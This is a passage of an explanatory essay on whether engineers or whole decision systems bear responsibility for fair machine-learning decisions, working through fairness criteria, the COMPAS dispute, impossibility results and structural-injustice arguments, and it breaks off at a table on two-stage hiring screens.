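# Who is responsible for fair machine learning decisions: individual engineers or the whole system?

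## What does it mean to ask who is responsible for a fair decision?

Fair machine learning is the study of how institutions can use trained programs, called models, to help decide about loans, jobs, medical care, bail or public benefits without treating people unjustly. A model turns data about a person into a score or a prediction. People who agree that a model has led to an unfair decision often disagree about who is responsible for it. Some hold the engineers responsible because fairness depends on the design choices they make while building the model, such as what to predict, which data to use and how high a score must be to trigger action. Supporters of the systemic view hold that fair decisions can come about only through the whole decision system, which is the model together with the institution, staff, rules, data and appeals around it, and through the society in which all of these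 operate.

### One welfare application

Take an invented case. Marta cleans offices by the hour and applies to her city for income support. A model processes her form and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the form contains a serious error. The welfare office sends every application that scores above 0.7 to an investigator and pays nothing until the investigator has finished. Marta's form scores 0.74. It is in fact correct, and she goes five weeks without money. (Amsterdam has tried to build a fair model for work of this kind.)

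Many people contributed to those five weeks. Legislators wrote the income limits and the penalties for misreporting. Finance officials set the welfare office's budget, which determined the number of investigators. The office's director decided to use a model, and someone in procurement wrote the contract. At the developer, the organisation that builds the model, a manager defined the product, data scientists picked the records, and engineers trained and tested the program. Caseworkers had produced those records years before by investigating some people and not others. The welfare office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make decisions. A team leader there set the threshold at 0.7, and a caseworker passed the application on without opening the file. An appeals board will hear Marta's complaint if she learns that she can make one. Her employer changes her hours every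 week, which made her income look odd on the form.

None of these people decided that Marta should wait five weeks. Each decided something smaller.

### How people build a model

*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) divides the making of a medical model into four stages, which fit a welfare model just as well.

The work starts with the choice of a problem. Somebody has to turn a broad aim, such as "stop wrong payments", into a quantity that a program can predict, which could be the chance that a form contains an error, the sum the city stands to lose, or the chance that an applicant is entitled to more than she asked for. Each would put different people at the top of the list. Lin and Chen point out that money and available data also influence the choice in medicine. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives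 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. An engineer who joins the project later inherits the choice of problem.

Next, the developer decides whose records to include in the data, which facts about each person to use (the features) and what to count as the right answer (the label). If a welfare model learns from past investigations, for example, its records show errors only where somebody looked for them. Faults at this stage are hard to diagnose. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates job candidates and marks women down also collects more women's records, but his model doesn't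 improve because its labels are human ratings of the candidates rather than measures of their actual ability, and the new labels have the same bias.

Engineers then train and test the model. They choose its type, whether to leave out facts such as sex or postcode, and the measure for picking the best version. The most accurate version overall may not have the lowest rate of false alarms. Engineers test the chosen version on records held back from training, and a group with few records in that set can fare badly without anyone noticing.

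The last stage is use. Someone sets the threshold and decides who sees the score and what happens to people above the threshold. The developer may make these choices or leave them to the deployer, and staff may then use the score differently. Suresh and Guttag warn that a judge may read a risk score in ways its builders never expected. Lin and Chen note that a model that assists doctors in a rich hospital may largely replace doctors' judgement in a poor one. The decisions then change the world from which the next round of data comes. So design choices occur in all four stages, but people with the job title of engineer make only some of them.

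### What the fairness criteria compare

A fairness criterion is a statistical condition that compares a model's results across groups. Suppose the welfare office later checks every form and learns which ones contained an error. Group A consists of 1,200 people who, like Marta, work irregular hours, and Group B consists of 1,200 people on a fixed monthly wage. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
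|---|---|---|
| Wrong form, flagged (true positive) | 420 | 252 |
| Wrong form, not flagged (false negative) | 180 | 108 |
| Correct form, flagged (false positive) | 280 | 168 |
| Correct form, not flagged (true negative) | 320 | 672 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome which the model predicts. Here that outcome is a wrong form, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, since people with irregular earnings find the income question easier to get wrong. Three criteria come up again and again:

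- Equal selection rates. The model should flag the same share of each group. It flags 700 of 1,200 people in group A (58%) and 420 of 1,200 in group B (35%), so it fails.
- Equal false positive rates. Among people whose forms are correct, the model should flag the same share of each group. It flags 280 of 600 in group A (47%) and 168 of 840 in group B (20%), so it fails again.
- Equal precision, also called predictive parity. Among the people whom the model flags, the same share should really have a wrong form. The share is 60% in both groups, so it passes.

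Marta is one of the 280. Her complaint concerns the false positive rate, because she filled in her form correctly and was more than twice as likely to be flagged as a correct applicant in group B. The caseworker has reason to care about precision, since a flag that was right 60% of the time in one group and 30% in the other would be hard to act on. Equal selection rates can be unfair, even though they look like the simplest kind of equality. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) gives the example of predicting who will reoffend. If men reoffend more often than women, a rule that forces equal results on both could keep women in prison longer than their risk warrants.

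### The COMPAS dispute

These criteria became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts consult when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with arrests over the following two years. They counted every score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had such a score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The reporters concluded that the tool was biased.

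Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied by citing the tool's precision, the share of defendants with a higher-risk score who went on to reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The label therefore meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and both sides' calculations were correct.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped non-reoffenders from the data if they could not follow them for two full years, but had kept 998 reoffenders in the same position. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes precision. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the false positive rates are calculated only from people who did not reoffend and so do not change. A deeper worry is that the records show new arrests, not new crimes, and police forces may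 not catch offenders from different groups at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, raises this as a limit on her own analysis of the same data.

### Why the criteria collide

Chouldechova also showed that the clash was bound to happen. Four quantities describe how a model performs on a group at a given threshold. The base rate is p. The precision, or positive predictive value, is PPV. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of true cases that the model misses, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-cases that it flags. They obey one equation:

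FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people there are pN true cases, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them. By the definition of precision (PPV), it also raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every case it catches. Dividing the number of false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who are not cases gives the equation.

The two welfare groups in the table both have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3. For both, the middle factor is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the last is 0.7, so their product is 0.47. With a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.47. With a base rate of 0.3, the first factor is 0.43 and the false positive rate drops to 0.20. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates,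 unequal false negative rates, or both.

A manager or court that asks someone to satisfy every criterion at once, including equal false negative rates, is therefore asking for the impossible unless the base rates are equal. Even a model that made no errors would match on precision and both error rates but not on selection rates, because it would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept. If the welfare office keeps precision equal and lowers group A's false positive rate to 20%, then by the equation the group's false negative rate rises to 70%, and the model misses 420 of 600 wrong forms instead of 180. Chouldechova similarly found that matching COMPAS's false positive rates at equal precision would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

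The office could instead give up equal precision and equalise the two error rates. It could do this without improving anything, by flagging another 224 correct forms in group B at random. Group B's false positive rate would then also be 47%, its precision would fall to 39%, and Marta's situation would not change. The equation doesn't show which of these outcomes is fairest, and Binns concludes that somebody has to make hard choices between the measures before the technical work can begin.

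Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, later extended the result from a single threshold to whole scores. They sort fairness criteria into three families, which require scores to have the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution once the true outcome is fixed, or the same meaning in both groups. If base rates differ, no informative score can satisfy two of the three unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion in their proof requires some quantity to have the same average in both groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on a finite list while the average of some other quantity still differs.

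The theorem does not prove that every model wrongs someone, because it treats every difference between the groups' data as a potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would mind. It does mean that the welfare office cannot have its model certified as fair. Smola and Smola show that approximate fairness is still possible, but it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the gap between the groups' base rates.

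One way out is to change the base rates themselves, which is mostly beyond an engineer's reach. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends removing the imbalance in society by addressing its causes. In Marta's city, that could be as modest as an income question that people with changing hours can answer correctly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes another way, using a model in which people decide whether to comply based on the consequences of being classified. An institution first equalises the error rates, then sets the fines or benefits so that both groups comply equally often. Error rates and precision are then both equal across the groups, but the same classification may bring a heavier penalty in one group than in the other. The scheme also depends on people being able to respond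 to incentives, and a higher fine does little to help someone who misunderstood the form.

### Injustice without a culprit

None of this explains why the base rates differ. If people with irregular hours have trouble with the form, and employers set those hours, and the law allows them to, then perhaps no single person caused group A's disadvantage. Philosophers call this structural injustice.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, explains structural injustice through the story of Sandy, a single mother of two whose building has been bought by a developer who plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for a flat nearer to work. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but flats near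 the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She accepts a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that the landlord requires the usual deposit of three months' rent. She cannot pay it and now faces homelessness.

No one in the story cheats Sandy or breaks the law. Young argues that her situation isn't bad luck like a lightning strike either, because a city with this sort of housing market will predictably have too few decent homes that people like her can afford. Buyers, lenders, brokers, developers and planners all pursue ordinary aims under accepted rules, and together their actions produce the shortage. Structural injustice, then, consists of social processes that systematically disadvantage some groups and widen the options of others, even when no single person does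 wrong. Young acknowledges that some people might call Sandy's situation merely a misfortune, but for most of the lecture she takes the injustice as given.

Marta's case resembles Sandy's only in part. Nobody designed the housing market, whereas a welfare office has a director, a contract and a threshold that a particular person typed in. Some of what happened to Marta may be structural, and some may be an ordinary mistake by someone who could have known better.

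That is why "who is responsible?" can be two different questions. Someone asking it may want to know whom to blame. Young calls the ordinary way of answering this the liability model: find the agent whose action caused the harm, check that the agent acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and then punish the agent or demand compensation. Blaming an agent for a past action in this way usually clears everyone else. Or the person asking may want to know who now has to change things. That duty can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy, because they take part in the process that produces the harm. Several people can share it, and one person's share does not excuse the others. Young later called this account the social connection model. Young does not want to abolish blame, and a landlord who discriminates deserves it, but punishing that landlord would not have lowered Sandy's deposit.

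Suppose an inquiry clears the caseworker who passed on Marta's file. She followed the rules and had forty other files that day. It would still make sense to tell her she should report how often the flags turn out to be wrong.

### Three claims in one

The systemic view bundles together three claims, and each of them comes in a strong and a weak form.

| Claim about | Strong form ("only the system") | Weak form ("not the model alone") |
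|---|---|---|
| What is fair | Only a decision system in its social setting can be fair or unfair. A model by itself is neither. | A model can have fair or unfair features, but they do not settle whether the decisions are fair. |
| What brings fairness about | Only changes to the system or to society can make decisions fair. | Design choices can help, but they cannot make decisions fair without other changes. |
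| Who has the duty to act | Only institutions, or the public as a whole, have the duty. Individual engineers have none. | Engineers have a duty, and so do other people. |

The weak claim about what is fair is well supported. A false positive is a grievance when the prediction is used to send somebody to jail, but the same error may be welcome when the prediction is used to provide extra support, a contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws from the legal literature. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that even a perfect forecast of who will reoffend may not be a morally acceptable ground for treating people differently. The strong claim has serious opponents. The philosopher Brian Hedden, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that a risk score must carry the same evidential weight in every group, and that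 one can check this without knowing anything about the groups' history. If Hedden is right, a model can be unfair by itself.

The conflict between fairness criteria supports only the weak form of the claim about what brings about fairness. No design choice can satisfy every criterion when base rates differ, but design choices still make a difference. In the welfare example, one way of equalising the error rates exposed 224 more people with correct forms to an investigation, and an individual could choose or reject that method.

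The claim about duty needs its own argument because it doesn't follow from either of the other claims. An engineer who cannot make a benefits system fair by herself may still have to do her part, just as, on Young's account, a home buyer shares responsibility for a housing shortage that she cannot end alone. Nor does the duty end once a system satisfies a fairness criterion. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) argues that practitioners must keep questioning the ethics of what they build even after it meets some minimum standard of equality.

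Lin and Chen mix the strong and weak forms in one argument. Their view of fairness is close to the strong form, since they locate bias in how such systems prop up an unjust society, not in the algorithms themselves. Their view of remedies takes the weak form, because they treat technical tools as part of the response but not a full solution. Their view of duty also takes the weak form, because they hold software engineers responsible, along with everyone else who takes part in the structure. Someone who accepts their whole account of bias therefore still has no reason to excuse the engineer who chose the label.

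## Why do critics say a model cannot be fair on its own?

Suppose the welfare office gives in, its engineers rebuild the model until it flags 20% of the correct forms in both groups, and the city announces that the model is now fair. Critics can accept that figure and still object that it describes only the model, while Marta complained about going five weeks without money.

Several writers have turned this objection into an argument. Their versions differ, but most of them share four steps:

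1. A score affects a person only through an institution. Officials, rules and budgets turn it into a payment, a delay or a night in jail.
2. A fairness criterion covers only the model's results and not what the institution does with them.
3. History shapes both the data and what a decision does to a person. Past treatment of a group affects the records from which the model learns, and it also affects how badly a given decision hurts someone.
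4. Therefore a model can meet the criterion while the institution's decisions remain unfair.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but they support only a modest conclusion. If officials depart from the model's output, we can't learn much about their decisions from a guarantee about that output. The critics' argument depends mostly on the step about history, which supports the stronger claim that the decisions can be unfair even when officials follow the model exactly.

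That step combines a factual claim with a moral one. Few people dispute the factual claim that past injustice leaves traces in records, savings and health, and that five weeks without income is a nuisance to one applicant and a disaster to another. The moral claim, which often goes unstated, is that an institution acts unfairly when it passes on the effects of an injustice that somebody else committed. A person who rejects the moral claim can accept the factual one and still call the decision fair.

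The four steps together do not establish the strong claim that a model by itself is neither fair nor unfair. That claim also requires a premise about what kinds of things can be fair or unfair.

### Between the score and the decision

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice. They consider it a category error to apply the word to a tool apart from its setting, because a tool alone cannot have that property. They trace the mistake to abstraction, the practice of describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Computer science students learn this early, and it works well for sorting a list but badly for judging a bail system.

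They describe five traps that this habit leads to. The framing trap is the most relevant to steps 1 and 2. A developer might promise a court that, if it uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the tool only produces a score, and the court decides whether to release people, set bail or detain them. Judges follow the recommendation in some cases and ignore it in others. If a judge overrides it mostly in one type of case, the promise may not hold.

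Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes a 2018 study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson of what happened after Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail. White defendants gained more than Black defendants, though the tool was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

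Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. Before the tool arrives, judges in both counties release 40% of defendants, regardless of race. Afterwards, the rural judges release 60% and the urban judges 45%, still regardless of race. Across the two counties, 54.6% of white defendants (765 of 1,400) are now released, compared with 47.5% of Black defendants (285 of 600). An auditor who tested only the tool could not have found this seven-point gap.

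The Kentucky finding is the best evidence for the modest conclusion because it doesn't depend on any view about past injustice or what justice demands. But it comes from only one state, and the direction of the effect depended on which judges happened to respond. If the urban judges had used the tool more readily than the others, the same tool would have narrowed the gap.

The other traps that Selbst and colleagues describe are good warnings, but someone could heed all of them and still think that a model can itself be unfair. One trap is carrying a tool from one setting to another where people have different concerns about fairness, which can happen even between two court districts. Another is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. A risk score at sentencing measures only dangerousness, and a judge who sees it every day may come to neglect the other purposes of punishment,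 of which the paper lists at least six. A third is starting from the technology, so that nobody asks whether to build it.

Of the traps Selbst and colleagues describe, the one they call formalism comes closest to supporting the claim that a model cannot be fair on its own. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires her for a lawful reason does not, although the outcome is the same. Fairness criteria mostly compare outcomes, so they miss this difference. Selbst and colleagues add that the meaning of fairness varies with context and that people dispute it politically. A programmer who writes one definition into code therefore takes a side in that dispute.

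The critics compare a model without its social setting to a mobile phone without a network, a charger or anyone to call. The comparison is good, but it also suggests that a model can have faults of its own. A phone needs a network to make a call, but one with a broken microphone is a bad phone on any network. The critics' remedy is also milder than the phrase "category error" suggests. They advise engineers to widen the boundary of their analysis to include at least one social element, such as the judge's behaviour, and then to assess the fairness of that larger system.

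### How history gets in

Lin and Chen argue that AI bias lies in how a system reinforces an unjust society, and they go further than Selbst and colleagues on step 3. One of their medical examples is a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It takes race as an input and gives Black and Hispanic women lower scores, because studies had found a correlation between race and success. Nobody has established the cause, which may be that these women had worse access to medical care. An engineer who uses such scores in a new model carries the old inequality into it, and the model may then advise against a vaginal birth for women who could have had one successfully.

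Lin and Chen also count harms that don't involve anyone getting a smaller share of something. They mention a health-tracking app that launched without a way to record menstruation and a search engine that linked Black women with degrading stereotypes. Comparing error rates would not reveal either problem. Lin and Chen conclude that a system that performs equally well for every group may still help reproduce an unjust society.

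In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that fairness criteria miss so much partly because nearly all of them rest on distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with who should get how much of what. They address how loans, jobs or correct predictions are distributed. Some injustices lie in who holds power over whom, and distributing loans differently will not remove them.

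Her example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has moved in and its well-paid staff are buying up the housing. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm, which now satisfies a fairness criterion called equality of opportunity, and she receives the maximum amount. The company boasts that it has built social justice into its software. But rents are still rising, and Mandy will probably end up deep in debt and worse off than before.

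The example persuades partly because the company that sells the fair algorithm also helped to cause the shortage. If the company were instead a small credit union that had no part in the rise in rents, Mandy would be in the same trouble, but it would be odd to say that the credit union treated her unfairly. So Mandy's story shows that a fair allocation can leave an injustice untouched, not that the allocation was unfair. Kasirzadeh accepts something like this, since she grants that fairness criteria can have a local justification and treats structural and distributive justice as complementary.

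*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two imaginary police systems to examine when history makes the use of evidence itself unfair. One sends patrols to places where past records predict crime. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. Segregation and neglect have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more officers there and expose innocent residents to more wrongful stops.

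Many people nevertheless find the first system less fair than the second. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that an institution compounds an injustice when it relies on evidence that reflects an earlier one, but Loi and colleagues point out that this objection applies to both systems. They propose testing whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime, but past crime locations would lose most of their predictive value, except around places such as busy stations and nightlife districts. They recommend more caution about punishing people on evidence that fails this test.

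Their test makes the moral half of step 3 more precise, and engineers can apply it before they choose a feature. In Marta's city, irregular hours predict a wrong form largely because the form suits people with a monthly wage. If that counts as an injustice, irregular hours fail the test. But somebody has to decide what a just world would look like and which features would still predict which outcomes in it, and people will disagree about both.

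The newest version of the structural critique focuses on measuring structural injustice. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers look too much at traits such as race and sex and too little at social determinants, by which they mean measurable conditions of a place or institution, such as school funding per pupil. A postcode can stand in for several social determinants, but it is not one itself because it is not a condition that a government can improve, as school quality is. Standard test datasets often leave out information about social determinants.

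Tang and colleagues analyse a simplified model of college admissions with a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are relatively more common in the poor region, and an applicant's preparation depends on region, not race. The paper shows that a policy aimed at race alone can add a new structural injustice. The set-up suggests that the extra places may go to minority applicants from the rich region at the expense of majority applicants from the poor one. If critics can build measures of this sort, the narrowness described in step 2 is partly due to the criteria researchers have favoured so far. Better criteria could cover more of the decision system, but they would not settle which conditions are unjust.

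### Judging the bureaucracy

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fair machine learning, has since become sceptical of much of the field. He writes that people who ask whether an algorithm is fair can mean two things. They may be asking about the program's statistical properties, but these have only a tenuous connection with what happens to anyone, so it is a category error to treat the answer as a verdict on fairness. Or they may be asking about the whole decision-making system, which nobody can judge by looking at the algorithm.

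Narayanan's strongest example comes from hiring. Vendors advertise that their screening software has passed a bias audit, but they have not let outsiders test whether it can predict who will do the job well. Journalists who tried one video-interview tool found that the same recording scored much higher after they added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A tool that scored people at random would do well in many audits, because it would select the same share of every group and have the same error rates in each, but applicants would still have to perform for a machine whose scores were meaningless. Narayanan observes that employers often use such tools on shop and call-centre workers but rarely on software engineers. No criterion applied to one system at a time can detect that disparity.

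This argument reaches step 4 without relying on history, but it needs a broad idea of what can make a decision wrong, one that includes pointlessness and indignity. Narayanan welcomes that breadth. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, and answers that people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not yet committed.

He proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", his term for decision systems. (He uses "bureaucracy" without the usual sneer, and for companies as well as governments.) Many technologists picture a bureaucracy as a place where leaders set goals, experts find the best policy and staff apply it, so that a model can take over everything after the first stage. Narayanan finds this wrong throughout:

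- Leaders rarely settle their goals in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators find out what they value by choosing between concrete policies. A model needs its target at the start, and whoever supplies it may lack the authority to do so.
- Analysts tend to take the budget as fixed and work on the ranking. Under some conditions a welfare agency does more good by helping more people with a cruder model.
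- Staff do more than apply rules. Judges often override risk scores for a moral reason that the design left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they knew things that it did not.

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the conflict between fairness criteria. It distinguishes formal algorithmic fairness, which looks for a mathematical property that the model should have, from substantive algorithmic fairness, which starts from the social conditions that make the criteria conflict and the harm that follows from a score. Substantive fairness includes judging when formal methods are appropriate, rather than supplying a better formula.

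In the welfare case, the office might keep paying applicants while an investigator checks their forms. The equation that links the error rates would still hold, and group A would still have more false alarms than group B. But a false alarm would mean an interview for Marta instead of the loss of five weeks' income, so the inequality would matter far less. Engineers who looked only for a better model would not find this remedy, because it doesn't change the model.

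The software still needs attention. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and criticised both purely social and purely technical approaches. They point out that a law forbidding organisations to collect data on sex or ethnicity, though it sounds protective, takes away the data engineers need to detect and correct discrimination. Narayanan himself lists cases in which attention to a biased tool did some good. Amazon scrapped a program that marked down women's CVs, and police in England changed a risk tool that had raised concerns about people from poorer areas.

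### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden agrees with much of what the critics say, but he replies to them with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Everyone receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes into room A or room B, also at random. An algorithm gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

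Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
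| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistakes overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Every row differs, yet the algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anything could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and so that none of the criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness. He tests eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups, which requires that, among people with a given score, the share who turn out to be heads should equal that score in each room. The criteria he rules out include equal precision, the measure that COMPAS's developer relied on.

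People in room B are hard to predict because their coins are nearly even. Unequal error rates can therefore arise when one group's cases are less clear-cut, even if nothing is unfair. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Narayanan's textbook similarly treats the criteria as diagnostics, not as constraints to satisfy.

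Hedden then argues, in a passage that Lin and Chen quote with approval, that when decisions based on a prediction are unjust, the unfairness may lie outside the prediction itself. It may come from the background conditions of society, from how people act on the predictions, or from side effects such as strengthened stereotypes, and the best response may be to change one of those. For example, he suggests that if a congestion charge burdens poor drivers, a city can keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners.

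So Hedden accepts step 4. He disagrees with Selbst and Narayanan about the category claim, because he thinks the algorithm in the example is fair, and anything that can be fair can also be unfair. If the algorithm's scores meant different things in rooms A and B, he would say it treated people differently because of their room.

Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from the rooms in his coin example. Nobody has oppressed the people of room B, and being in room B does not affect anyone's coin, so the example in effect describes a world without step 3. He tries to extend it by supposing that people acquired their features through an unjust process and only then went into the rooms at random. The algorithm still does no wrong to anyone because of their room. But in that version the injustice has nothing to do with the rooms, so the example does not settle the cases critics care about,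 where people are disadvantaged because of the group they belong to.

A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute grants that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in every possible system, but argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that the criteria may be necessary for some of them. Real applicants do not come with labels, so somebody chooses which facts to use as evidence. If a welfare office knows a lot about salaried people and little about cleaners, its difficulty in making predictions about cleaners comes partly from that choice.

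### When is unequal performance itself a wrong?

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone turn that thought into a principle. As Loi and colleagues report it, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Suppose the welfare office could add payroll records that would cut group A's false alarms from 47% to 30% but raise group B's from 20% to 21%. On this principle, the old model was unjust even before any caseworker acted on it.

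Lazar and Stone, however, do not look at the model in isolation. On their view, the same gap in performance matters more in a society that treats the worse-served group more unjustly, and more again if the injustice caused the gap. They judge the model, but some of their reasons are facts about society, just as a ladder may be unsafe only because of who climbs it and what it leans on. The category argument confuses what is being judged with the reasons for the judgement.

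Margaret Mitchell, in a chapter in the same 2026 volume as Narayanan's, also ties fairness to context. She denies that fairness has an ideal definition independent of particular settings and their outcomes. Her view fits the ladder as well as it fits the category claim, because judging a model can require knowing its context.

Loi and colleagues find a limit to Lazar and Stone's principle. They imagine two police systems operating in the same unjust society, so the principle cannot explain why the one that relies on past records seems worse. The principle covers how well a model performs for different groups, but some complaints are about the kind of evidence the model uses.

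### Whose idea of justice?

The critics' conclusions from step 3 all depend on its moral half. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* challenges that half. The paper argues that calling an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign is a demand that somebody change it, and that people who exercise power over others may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it. It finds that the common accounts of algorithmic bias fail this condition in two ways.

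Requiring a model to perform equally well for every group assumes that inequality is bad in itself. For example, suppose trained staff catch 90% of serious cases of diabetic eye disease in every group, while a screening program catches 97% in an ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would reject the program because it creates a gap where there was none. Someone who thinks justice means enough for everybody, or priority for the worst off, may see nothing wrong, because members of M do better than before.

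Critics also assume that any contribution to an unjust situation is wrong. Suppose that members of group M already attend screening less often, because insecure work makes it hard to take time off, and account for 7.3% of referrals to specialists. For every 1,000 referrals that the staff used to make, the program would make about 1,109. Referrals of M members would rise from 73 to about 79, but their share would fall to 7.1%. The program would widen an unjust disparity while helping both groups. The paper compares this to Taylor Swift's ticket sales, which may add to unjust inequalities of wealth although she does nothing wrong by selling tickets. Young's story of Sandy also implies that people can contribute to injustice without doing wrong.

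This is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that using a model is wrong simply because it makes an unjust disparity worse. It is less of a problem for the rest of the argument. The Kentucky gap shows that a tool's properties do not determine the pattern of decisions, whatever one thinks of equality. The paper's condition is also about when people may press a charge of bias on others, and a charge can be true even if it fails the condition. Another worry is that the condition favours the least demanding of the reasonable theories, and so tends to protect existing arrangements.

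The paper does not rule out all charges of bias. If the program caught only 89% of cases in group M, it would fall below the standard of care that doctors owe every patient, and using it on them would be wrong under every reasonable theory. Marta may have a similar complaint, one that does not depend on egalitarianism. She did nothing wrong, the office had a duty to pay her, and for five weeks she had less than a decent minimum under almost any theory of what that is.

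### Where fairness is found

The first of the systemic view's three claims is about what can be fair or unfair. Critics have established its weak form, that a model can meet a fairness criterion and still contribute to unfair decisions. Their evidence includes a real bail system as well as thought experiments. They have not established the strong form, that a model itself cannot be fair or unfair. If scores mean different things for different groups, or a screening program falls below the standard of care for one group, one can sensibly call the defect unfair and locate it in the model, even where it takes knowledge of the setting to see why it matters.

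Neither result settles who has to act, because the person who ought to deal with an unfairness may not be the one who caused it. In Kentucky the gap arose from the judges' responses. No single judge could have seen it, but someone at the court administration or the tool's developer with the figures for every county could have. Conversely, when a model's scores are miscalibrated for one group, the defect is in the program, but a welfare office that learns of it has a reason to stop sending people to investigators immediately, before any engineer has found the cause.

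## How can fair parts add up to an unfair whole?

Kentucky's gap in release rates could open even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked out how general this effect is, mostly by proof and partly by measurement. Their results are the most rigorous support for the systemic view of what brings fairness about, because they describe cases where everyone meets a standard of fairness in their own part of the work and the whole still fails it. But the cases differ a good deal in who could have prevented the harm.

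### Two screens in a row

Suppose an employer screens applicants twice, first with a program that reads CVs and then with an online test, and interviews only those who pass both. Two groups each have 100 qualified applicants.

| Qualified applicants who would pass | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| CV screen | 50 | 50 |
| Online test, if all 100 took it | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 25 |

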